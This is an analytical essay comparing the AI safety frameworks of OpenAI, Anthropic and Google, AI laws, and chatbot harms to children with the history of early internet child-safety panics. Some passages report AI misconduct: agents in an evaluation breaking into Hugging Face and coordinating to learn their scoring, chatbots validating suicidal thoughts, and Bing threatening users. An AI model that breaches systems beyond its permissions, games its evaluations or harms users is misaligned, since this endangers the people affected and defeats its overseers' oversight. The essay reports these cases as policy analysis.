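The frameworks are built around thresholds. The company describes something a model might become able to do, works out what harm could follow, and tests how close new models are to being able to do it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, has a threshold for a model that gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could offer. OpenAI must add safeguards before releasing a model that crosses this threshold.

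The table compares the OpenAI thresholds with those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, along with nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | Yes | Yes |
| AI that greatly speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
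| AI that deceives or sabotages the people overseeing it | Yes | Under study, no threshold yet | Yes, at a lower level of severity |
| Manipulation of people on a large scale | No | No | Yes, as an exploratory threshold |

All three companies reserve their frameworks for extreme harm, but they define it differently. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI also requires that there be a plausible route to the harm, that the company can measure the ability that leads to it, that people cannot cause it without advanced AI, and that it be either immediate or impossible to put right. Anthropic gives no number and refers to the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence.

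These conditions matter a great deal for harms that build up one person at a time. Suppose a chatbot with a billion users contributed to one death per 500,000 users each year. That would be 2,000 deaths a year, enough to meet OpenAI's threshold for deaths. But OpenAI could change the chatbot after the first deaths, so it might reasonably conclude that the harm could be remedied and leave it out of the framework. A virus that killed 2,000 people would qualify because nobody could recall it.

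The companies themselves chose which dangers their frameworks cover. OpenAI uses its own research and consults academics, industry bodies and the US government, and a group of its leaders approves each threat model. Google relies on internal expertise and outside research, which it describes as early. The companies also borrow from each other; OpenAI based its five criteria partly on a framework by Meta. Most of the evidence is expert judgment and tests of what models can do, because the worst harms haven't happened. Waiting for a record of such harms would defeat the purpose of the frameworks, but without one, the companies have much less to check their choices against than child-safety researchers had by 2004.

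AI companies' decisions on manipulation show how uncertain the choice of which threats to track can be. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025 because it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that Google added "harmful manipulation" to its own framework five months later. Google still describes the research on this danger as "nascent." Its threshold covers people who misuse a persuasive model to change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, so it is a poor fit for a chatbot that encourages a lonely user's delusions without anyone intending it to.

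### From company rules to law

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, where a model helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. The harm must come from a single incident, so the 2,000 separate deaths in the example above would not count.

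The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and they must also look for other risks.

The laws have already changed which dangers companies list. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document explaining how its practices met new legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). This document included harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had decided a year earlier not to count persuasion among the dangers it tracked most closely. The company also kept its original framework, so it now has two lists.

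### What goes wrong in ordinary use

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. Most came from a monitor run by the OECD, and the rest from two other public databases. Two researchers coded each incident separately, then resolved any disagreements. They recorded the harm to the child, any wider harm to society, and the one failure most directly responsible.

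| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How a company or institution deployed the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| A fault in the model itself | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

The largest group covers products that are unsuitable for the children using them or that break applicable rules. In 2023, for example, Snapchat's chatbot discussed adult topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. In another case, an AI system at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The software made an ordinary mistake, which became dangerous because no one checked the alert before the police acted.

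Sexual harm was the most common kind, with 316 incidents of sexualization and 131 of sexual exploitation, together a third of the total. Psychological harm accounted for 409 incidents, including 79 cases of compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. In one case from 2024, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI. Jiao and colleagues point out that a safety test that checks one reply at a time could miss this kind of harm, because every reply can be acceptable on its own.

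These are counts of reports, so they have the same weakness as NCMEC's figures on sextortion. Journalists and courts notice a death or a faked nude more readily than a child who slowly stops seeing friends. Reported incidents rose sharply after 2022, but so did interest in AI, which may explain part of the rise. The databases also include recommendation systems and voice assistants, so the total is a poor measure of incidents involving chatbots alone. The researchers agreed only moderately on what had gone wrong, and they treat those findings as provisional. Some of the categories they found hardest to tell apart, such as inappropriate and noncompliant products, share a single row of the table, so the four totals are probably more reliable than the detailed categories.

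In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida did so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says that it has "industry-leading" protections for young users and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. It also faces more than a dozen private suits. In one, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts (Saha, Yu and Wang, *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, 2026).

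In 2008, attorneys general wanted MySpace to keep dangerous adults away from children. Their successors claim that the product itself caused the harm. None of the thresholds in the three frameworks describes what they allege, though other rules cover parts of it.

| Harm | Threshold in the three frameworks | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot reinforces a user's delusions or suicidal thoughts | None | OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT (October 2025); California's law on companion chatbots (in force since January 2026) |
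| A pupil makes a fake nude of a classmate | None | The federal Take It Down Act (2025), if someone publishes it |
| Someone uses AI to manipulate many people | Google (September 2025) | The EU code (July 2025) |
| Someone uses AI to make a biological weapon | All three | SB 53 and the EU code |

OpenAI's October 2025 changes to ChatGPT covered psychosis and mania, self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. The company worked with mental health experts to train ChatGPT to recognize distress and direct people to professional care. California's law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

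The companies deliberately left these harms out of their frameworks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each explain that other policies cover less severe risks. This is sensible if those policies are equally strict. But the frameworks commit a company to setting thresholds, and often to publishing its tests, while a product team can change how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager without stating in advance what result would make it withdraw the product.

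### Tests of how chatbots treat children

Researchers have begun to measure some of these harms before they lead to lawsuits. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models with 500 prompts. Some prompts imitate a child in distress or becoming attached to the chatbot, and others imitate someone who wants help grooming, impersonating or blackmailing a child. The models failed on between 2% and 58% of the prompts.

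A gap that wide suggests that developers could avoid most of these failures, since at least one already does. The scores are uncertain, though, because three AI models assigned them after the researchers calibrated the models against the judgments of parents and clinicians, and two parents rating the same reply agreed only 78% of the time. The benchmark also measures only how often a model fails, so a clumsy reply counts as much as a dangerous one. The old surveys of online solicitation likewise did not weigh incidents by severity.

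A benchmark can only reveal the problems its designers thought of. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) studied 17 systems for classifying harmful content or testing child safety. Of the 144 categories defined clearly enough to code, 104 describe what a model might say, and 25 describe what the user intends. Only 15 concern the user's own condition or the system's effect on them. None covers a child who reveals that another person is hurting them.

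Egal and Taskin tested six popular chatbots with five invented conversations. In one, a child asks for help with homework about volcanoes and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. None of the 30 replies included the kind of open question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. All six chatbots recognized the danger when a child openly described a friend's abuse and asked how to keep it secret. Egal and Taskin wrote the conversations and scored the replies themselves, and five conversations are too few to estimate how often chatbots miss hints of abuse.

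Early internet safety lessons about online strangers did little for a girl whose stepfather was abusing her, and an AI system that checks only for dangerous replies and malicious users does little for her either. Adding a category for abuse at home would be difficult. Children often complain about their parents, so a sensitive detector would raise many false alarms, and telling a parent could make things worse if the parent is the abuser. Existing filters are also designed to block messages, which is the wrong response to a child asking for help.

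Many proposed protections have never been properly tested. Saha and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found that, for most risks, researchers had only suggested remedies. They had built few of these and evaluated even fewer, and some evaluations measured whether the software worked rather than whether it protected anyone. Schools made a similar mistake when they taught internet safety for years before anyone ran a rigorous trial.

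### Comparing the two cases

The stranger-predator model began with vivid cases. Real abductions and televised stings convinced people that the danger was common before anyone had measured it. AI safety frameworks began with scenarios that experts had reasoned through, because there was no known mass killing with an AI-designed weapon. The vivid cases in AI mostly concern ordinary use, such as a boy who died after months of talking to a chatbot. If public attention works as it did in 2006, it may push officials to focus on these harms regardless of how common they are.

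In the child-safety case, the attorney general then repeated *Dateline*'s figure of 50,000 predators, which gave it unearned authority. *Dateline* credited the figure to law enforcement, and the attorney general credited it to *Dateline*. AI threat models have circulated in a similar way. The companies wrote their lists of dangers first, legislators drew on them, and OpenAI then cited the resulting laws in a new document. Unlike the 50,000 figure, whose source nobody could examine, these lists give reasons that anyone can examine. But a legislator who cites the companies' agreement as evidence that a danger is the most serious one may be counting a single judgment several times.

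The companies also have interests, as MySpace did. A company that chooses its own threat models might prefer remote dangers to harms it is already being sued over. But it also has a reason not to announce that its product could help kill thousands of people, and its thresholds can require it to delay a profitable model. These incentives conflict, so they are a reason for outside scrutiny but don't show that the lists are wrong.

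Threats are better defined than they were in 2006. OpenAI states what it means by severe harm, while people who quoted "50,000 predators" rarely explained who counted as a predator. But definitions still vary. "Catastrophic" can mean more than 50 deaths under California's definition and something close to the end of civilization under Anthropic's, so two companies could both report that their models pose no catastrophic risk and mean very different things. Even a single company can find a threshold hard to define. Anthropic rewrote its definition of automated AI research in April and July 2026, and admitted in July that it had "proven difficult to operationalize."

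The last step was a remedy that officials could offer at once, such as "don't post your school's name." AI companies also have tools ready, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its conversations, restricting who uses it and guarding it against theft. These are reasonable defenses against a stranger who wants help making a weapon, and Anthropic also uses monitoring and code review against a model that might sabotage its work. They are less suited to a harm that develops over months of friendly conversation in which no message looks dangerous.

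The greatest difference from early internet child safety is that AI companies can test for a danger before anyone is hurt. To test for help with biological weapons, OpenAI takes a version of the model that almost never refuses and asks it about each stage of making a weapon, from the idea to the release. In 1997, nobody could run a comparable experiment on how chatrooms would change child abuse. Testing has already led OpenAI to warn on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the company's highest threshold for hacking.

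These tests show what a model could do, but not how many people would want to use it that way or how many would succeed. *Dateline*'s decoys had the opposite weakness, since they showed that some men were willing but not how often such men reached a real child. The tests are also getting harder to interpret. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, but that reaching this conclusion required more subjective judgment than it would like.

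There is also evidence from outside the planned tests that AI systems can behave as the catastrophic threat models describe. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had joined in, apparently to learn how OpenAI was scoring them.

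### Who can change the frameworks

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Its chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Google has published four versions of its framework since May 2024, and its internal bodies review the framework at least once a year. OpenAI issued the second version of its framework in April 2025. By contrast, Congress passed the school-filter law in 2000, but schools did not have to begin lessons on cyberbullying until 2012.

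Companies can revise a framework for different reasons, only some of which involve new evidence of danger. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that an early level of autonomous ability did not need the stricter safeguards it had planned, because it understood the threat better. Google also expanded its threat model as its understanding grew. The first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, and later versions added manipulation and a specific threshold for models that could evade human control.

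Other revisions respond to competition. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. In February 2026, it replaced this with plans it expects to carry out alone and recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow by itself. It argued that if careful companies paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace. GovAI judged it better to be honest about such limits than to keep promises the company would break. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. In 2025, OpenAI had similarly allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protections, as long as OpenAI stayed more protective than the rival.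 That update divided experts, according to Fortune (2025).

The competition argument doesn't change the threat model itself. A model that could help someone make a virus remains just as dangerous when a rival releases a similar one, although one company's restraint then prevents less harm. Several of the changes across the nine versions concerned what Anthropic would promise to do about the danger, so the number of versions overstates how often the company updated its view of the danger.

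Outsiders have some access, mostly to evidence about extreme risks. Anthropic promises to show unredacted risk reports to reviewers who have no financial interest in the company and to let them publish their criticism. It must do so when it has removed important information from the public report and a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, and the July change to the threshold's definition also affected when outside review is required. The trustees can ask for a review at any time, which is a useful check. OpenAI invites outside testers when it thinks a release needs them and they are available.

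None of these arrangements gives researchers records of how teenagers use chatbots. The attorneys general may obtain them through their lawsuits, as their predecessors could obtain data on sex offenders from MySpace. If they made the records public, researchers could check the allegations against ordinary conversations as well as the worst ones.

Systems for reporting incidents are also incomplete. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, describes how the company detects, investigates and reports them. The law covers events such as a stolen model that causes injury or a system that escapes control, so a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would probably not qualify. Reporting is weaker elsewhere. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026)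 assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable systems for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

### What would count as lock-in

A company policy that changes five times in five months is easy to revise, and its weakness is that the company can rewrite a commitment just as it becomes expensive to keep. A list of dangers is more likely to become locked in where laws, contracts and specialist teams come to depend on it.

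Manipulation will be a good test of whether AI threat models can be revised. If several years of research showed that AI models were no better at changing people's beliefs than ordinary advertising, Google could remove its exploratory threshold for manipulation, but companies that had signed the EU code would still have to assess the risk until someone amended the code. It would be lock-in if officials kept the requirement only because companies had already built the tests and hired the staff, but not if they kept it because the tests had turned out to catch another danger.

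Lock-in can also keep a danger off the list. Google's annual review can add new kinds of risk, and OpenAI periodically reviews the dangers it tracks, but both companies look for harm that meets their own definitions of severe. If good evidence showed that chatbots were contributing to many separate suicides, OpenAI's reviewers could apply their five criteria correctly and still leave those deaths out of the framework. Someone would have to question the criteria themselves, and neither company has said what evidence would lead it to do that.

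## Does the child-safety case show which AI risks to put first?

The largest AI companies cover weapons of mass destruction in their safety frameworks and leave a chatbot's effect on a lonely teenager to other policies. The history of early internet child safety seems to offer a reason to object to these priorities. Officials spent years guarding against frightening strangers while boyfriends, classmates and coaches did most of the harm. Perhaps people who worry about AI should likewise spend less time on catastrophe and more on the harm AI already does.

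### The argument in full

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. In early internet child safety, a dramatic but rare threat drew attention away from common harms.
2. Catastrophic AI risk is dramatic too, and nobody has shown that it is real.
3. When a dramatic, unproven threat competes with common harms, attention should move to the common harms.
4. Attention should therefore move from catastrophic AI risk to the harms AI does now.

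Nobody appears to have published this argument in exactly this form. It is reconstructed from similar arguments, most of which defend the conclusion without the child-safety history. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and prioritizes the suffering that existing and soon-to-exist technologies can cause. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) ranks risks by evidence. It puts job losses and concentrated power on the first level because people can already observe them, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) whose aims conflict with ours on the second.

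Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, make a more developed case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through society slowly, as earlier technologies did, and people to keep control of important decisions. If that is right, they argue, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press become far more important than catastrophe, because those harms come from people and organizations using AI for their own ends. This ranking depends on their forecast, so someone who expects AI to escape human control within a few years could accept everything they say about surveillance and still put catastrophe first.

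### Panic, marketing and decoys

The comparison with past scares comes mostly from writers on technology panics. Two people now making such arguments about AI, Adam Thierer and danah boyd, worked on the 2008 Harvard task force.

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, say that the risk of human extinction "gets most of the attention" in news coverage of AI. Their evidence comes mainly from 2023, when Time teased a cover story with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY." A Guardian editor reported that an article on worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on best cases. They also cite interviews with people who signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described, and many cared more about current problems, so a public warning can evidently misrepresent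 the views of people who sign it.

Weiss-Blatt and her coauthors say that calling a reaction a technopanic does not make the technology harmless. They mainly worry that frightened politicians will pass rules that block useful inventions. This worry is a reason to pay less attention to extinction risk, but a much weaker reason to write new rules for chatbots.

Unlike MySpace, AI companies have also warned that their own technology could be catastrophic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, call this an inverted moral panic. In a typical moral panic, authorities stir up fear of a group of outsiders. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that AI companies instead stir up fear of their own product, because a product that could destroy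 civilization must be powerful and therefore valuable. They probably overstate the companies' role. The leading examples of extreme rhetoric that Weiss-Blatt and colleagues collected come from columnists, academics and the heads of nonprofits, and executives appear mostly in a later discussion of motives.

boyd's argument is broader. Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, describe five "decoys," by which they mean debates that seem to hold AI companies to account but draw attention away from how those companies gain money and power. One is the debate about safety. While people discuss whether superintelligence will kill everyone, they say, a small group of companies and investors secures the chips, data centers and political influence. Other decoys are the debates over what AI is, whether it is inevitable, how many jobs it will disrupt and how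 to regulate it.

The paper by Vertesi and colleagues fits the argument from child safety poorly, although one of its authors was at the center of that dispute. They count arguments about whether a model is biased as a distraction, and they compare studying how workers use AI tools to cataloging deck chairs on the Titanic. They would put concentrated power first, ahead of many of the present harms that other critics want to discuss. Their claim that nearly every other criticism of AI helps the companies is difficult to test, because it is hard to say what a company would do differently if the claim were false.

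A danger may be real even if companies profit from people's fear of it, and the way to find out is to look at evidence of the harm itself. Companies can also profit from doubt. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries delayed regulation by demanding more proof. It also reports that five of the 17 people who wrote an article calling for "science- and evidence-based" AI policy had industry ties that the article did not list. Some critics therefore accuse the industry of exaggerating the danger to sell its products, while others accuse it of playing down the evidence to avoid rules. Both could be right, since companies differ and one company can do both, but neither accusation is evidence of how large the danger is.

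### Did the predator crowd out the bully?

Fear of predators took time from other topics in school internet-safety lessons. Most police presenters gave a single session, so an hour on men in chatrooms left no time for harassment or for boyfriends who demand pictures.

It is much less clear that the fear reduced the total effort against common harms. Worry about dangers such as predators led Congress to pay for the first national survey, which revealed how much harassment came from minors, and for investigators who could also arrest coaches and relatives. Without the fear of predators, Congress might have spent the money on bullying, but it might just as easily have spent nothing on children's online safety. The first premise is therefore true of the lessons but doubtful for the budget as a whole.

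For AI, the most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes. People who encountered stories about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about current harms. This counts against the idea that one worry displaces another in people's minds. It is little evidence about institutions, since committees can hold only so many hearings and foundations have limited money. The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

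Anyone who blames talk of extinction for the neglect of present harms also has to show that the talk caused it. Some critics say, for example, that such talk increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT raised interest and investment and the rapid progress then made people worry about extinction. In that case, the investment would have come anyway. Even if the talk did increase investment, critics would still have to show that the investment made people neglect other harms.

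*Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) describes another kind of distraction, in which companies' safety tests and training methods steer regulators toward voluntary standards that the industry controls. Companies did write their lists of dangers before legislators did, but California and the European Union passed laws despite the voluntary rules. California's laws on catastrophic risk and on companion chatbots took effect in the same month, so at least one legislature dealt with both, though nobody can know which other bills it might otherwise have passed.

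Even if people can worry about two risks at once, the remedies may conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that keeping powerful models in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence but would also concentrate the market, which makes ordinary abuses of power worse. Making the models freely available would reduce that concentration but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues disagree in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, saying that most real proposals are restrictions on large corporations or treaties between countries, and so could reduce both dangers. Whether remedies conflict depends on the measure, since a license that only the richest companies could afford would concentrate the market but a duty to report accidents would not.

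### A danger with no past cases

The second premise is that nobody has shown catastrophic AI risk to be real. In 1997, nobody had shown that most online offenders were deceitful strangers either, but the crimes were already happening, so researchers could count the cases. There has been no AI catastrophe to study in the same way.

The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that one is unlikely. If the yearly chance were 5%, which would be alarming, there would still be an 81% chance of no catastrophe in the four years since ChatGPT's release. If the yearly chance were 0.5%, that figure would be 98%. Four years without a catastrophe therefore barely help distinguish between the two rates. By the usual statistical standard, it would take 59 such years to make a yearly chance of 5% implausible, and about 600 for 0.5%. Even this assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, although AI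 systems become more capable every year.

Narayanan and Kapoor set the danger apart for a more careful reason. They call a risk "speculative" when it might really be zero and research could find out. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is different, they say, because observation is unlikely to settle whether it will happen. They consider the risk of an AI turning against human interests speculative, like the asteroid. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important.

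This is a claim about how organizations use AI, so fast progress in what AI can do does not refute it on its own. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that readers who came round to its view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood that view. But there is some evidence against the claim. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says this happened mostly without hospitals deciding on it. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, which is supposed to reveal dangerous behavior safely. Investigators found out what the agents had done, so the testing did not fail completely, but it caused some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

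The AI Futures Project also rejects the distinction itself. Forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 are below 16% and another quarter are above 40%. And nobody has a precise model of whether AI will erode social trust, one of the harms that Narayanan and Kapoor want to put first. This last point is a good one because it applies directly to the ranking. It has less force against harms whose victims researchers can interview, such as people wrongly arrested or girls whose classmates faked nude pictures of them. The evidence is strongest for specific harms like these and weaker for the large social changes often listed beside them.

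If research could show that the risk is zero, that is also a good reason to pay for it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that governments should try to reduce the uncertainty, and they point out that existing incident databases rely on news reports. Casper and colleagues add that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. A tester can quickly see whether a model insults an ethnic group, but finding that it describes the group in subtly worse terms takes much more work. Incident counts therefore miss some present harms as well as future ones.

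### What a unit of spending buys

The third premise assumes that common harms should come before rare ones. An invented example shows why that doesn't follow. Threat A causes 1,000 units of harm every year, and one unit of spending cuts this by 1%, saving 10 units. Threat B has a 0.5% chance each year of causing 1,000,000 units of harm, and one unit of spending cuts that chance to 0.4995%, saving 5 units on average. The money therefore does more good against A.

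If the yearly chance of B is 5% instead, the same spending saves 50 units and B should come first. At a chance of 1%, the two save the same amount.

In either case, the incident record would show 1,000 units of harm from A every year and, most likely, none from B. Even at a yearly chance of 5%, B would cause no incidents in about six decades out of ten. A planner who ranked the threats by incident counts would always choose A, and would be badly wrong if the chance were 5%.

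Ranking the threats by average harm would also be a mistake. At a chance of 0.5%, B causes an average of 5,000 units of harm a year, five times as much as A, but the money still does more good against A because A is easier to reduce.

Putting one risk first also need not mean spending everything on it. Each additional unit of spending on a risk usually does less good, because people take the easiest steps first. Suppose that four successive units of spending on risk A would prevent 10, 8, 6 and 4 units of harm, while each unit spent on risk B would prevent 5. A planner with four units should spend three on A and one on B.

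Narayanan and Kapoor think calculations like these cannot guide policy on AI. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. An AI catastrophe has no past cases and no exact model, so the estimates are personal judgments that often differ by a factor of ten or more. In the example, the right choice depends on whether the chance is above or below 1%, and nobody can estimate it that precisely. They also warn about assigning enormous values to outcomes. If B would cause a trillion trillion units of harm, it beats A at almost any chance above zero, so evidence about how likely B is no longer affects the choice.

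These are good reasons not to trust any single figure, but they don't justify treating the chance as zero, because zero is also a figure. A planner who doesn't know the chance can look for spending that helps whether the chance is high or low, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor call robustness. Suppose an incident-reporting system cuts the harm from A by 0.6% and the chance of B by 0.06% of its current value.

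| Yearly chance of B | Saved by spending on A | Saved by spending on B | Saved by spending on reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 5% | 10 | 50 | 36 |

Reporting is the best choice only in the middle row, but it saves at least 60% of what the best choice would save, whatever the chance of B. Spending on A saves only a fifth as much as the best choice if that chance is 5%, and spending on B saves nothing if it is zero. These figures are invented, and a real reporting system might do much less, so anyone who favors reporting rules because they help against every danger still has to show that they do.

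### When the skeptics are wrong

People who call a warning a panic are also describing how harm happens, and their account has the same five parts as any threat model. In the version by Weiss-Blatt and her coauthors, activists and executives do the harm, and the public loses useful inventions. The route is news coverage, the method is frightening claims, and the safeguard is sober analysis by policymakers. Like the stranger-predator model, this account could be accurate about some real cases and still be wrong about most.

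They offer four signs of a technopanic: religious language about the end of the world, repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping government action, and silence about the costs of that action. But how a warning sounds is a poor guide to whether it is true. Someone who called for sweeping government action against the new coronavirus in February 2020 would have shown at least one of these signs and been right.

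The AI Futures Project uses the same epidemic as its main example. On March 3, 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen contrasted "growthers," who looked at how fast the virus was spreading and expected a disaster, with "base-raters," who thought that most of the world, most of the time, does not change very quickly. Base-raters are usually right. The researchers who corrected the stranger-predator model reasoned much like base-raters when they compared a few hundred arrests with the tens of thousands for all sexual assaults on minors. Base-rate reasoning failed in 2020 because there was already strong evidence that the virus was an exception. People disagree about whether there is equally strong evidence that AI is one. The AI Futures Project thinks there is, because it expects AI to begin improving itself within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change.

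A correct judgment that a risk is small can become outdated. Researchers were right in 2009 that strangers were a small part of the danger to children online, but their finding did not prepare anyone for the gangs that began blackmailing teenage boys around 2022.

Casper and his coauthors quote three similar statements about waiting for better evidence, from a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, an opponent of action on climate change in 1990, and members of Congress who objected to a California AI bill in 2024. But people have also asked for more evidence when the alarm was false. Anyone who said in 2006 that there was no good evidence for the figure of 50,000 online predators would have been right, even though they would have sounded like the cancer doctor.

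Other examples from the early internet favor the skeptics. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan describe a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have made it a crime to post any description of bomb-making online. Congress eventually passed a narrower law against knowingly helping someone commit a crime. The government also tried for years to restrict encryption software, which now protects online banking, before courts and officials reversed the policy.

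We already know that the warnings about tobacco were right and that most of the warnings about online predators were wrong, so choosing either case as the comparison for AI settles the answer in advance. A fair comparison would need a list of warnings about new technologies, chosen without regard to how they turned out, and a count of how many came true. Even that would help only a little with AI, because few of the warnings would be about a technology that might act on its own.

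### Lessons about method

The child-safety case gives better guidance on how to investigate a danger than on which danger to put first. It suggests separating rules that produce information from rules that restrict what people may do. Casper and his coauthors call the first kind process rules, such as a law that makes food companies print nutrition facts, and the second kind substantive rules, such as a ban on an ingredient. They argue that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to require information sooner. Child safety fits this argument well. The first national survey was useful for years, whereas the 2006 bill to block MySpace in libraries would have restricted millions of people, and officials would have learned very little from it.

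They propose 15 rules of the first kind for AI. Developers would, for example, register their most advanced models, report serious incidents, let outsiders assess the risks and protect whistleblowers. None of these requires anyone to decide first whether catastrophe or ordinary harm matters more. In February 2025 the United States had only one of the 15 fully in place, a government institute for AI safety. They also treat the burden of such rules as mostly paperwork, which is too optimistic. NCMEC received more than a million reports from Amazon in 2025 that could not help anyone find a victim. A reporting rule for AI should therefore define an incident and specify what a report has to contain.

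Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that a restriction needs more evidence if it acts on harm that people only expect, limits people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these apply, the stronger the justification has to be. North Carolina's ban on registered sex offenders using social networks did badly by this standard because it limited thousands of people in case some of them contacted a child.

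Another lesson is to ask where a number came from. Jaan Tallinn, an investor in AI companies, said in 2023 that he had not met anyone in AI labs who put the risk of "blowing up the planet" below 1%. This may be an honest report of his conversations, but a listener needs to know whom he asked, what period they had in mind, and whether they all meant the same event. Without those answers, the 1% figure is little better as an estimate than *Dateline*'s figure of 50,000 predators. The same questions apply to counts of present harms, since "AI incidents" can include anything from a suicide to an unsuitable joke.

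Child-safety researchers also learned a lot by studying how offenders actually behaved. Narayanan and Kapoor say there is a striking lack of such knowledge about people who misuse AI. Interviews with investigators who have handled AI misuse cases could show whether criminals use AI to plan attacks, to write more convincing messages, or mostly for things they could already do. That evidence would test assumptions about some of the steps that lead to a first catastrophe, though it would not establish how likely one is.

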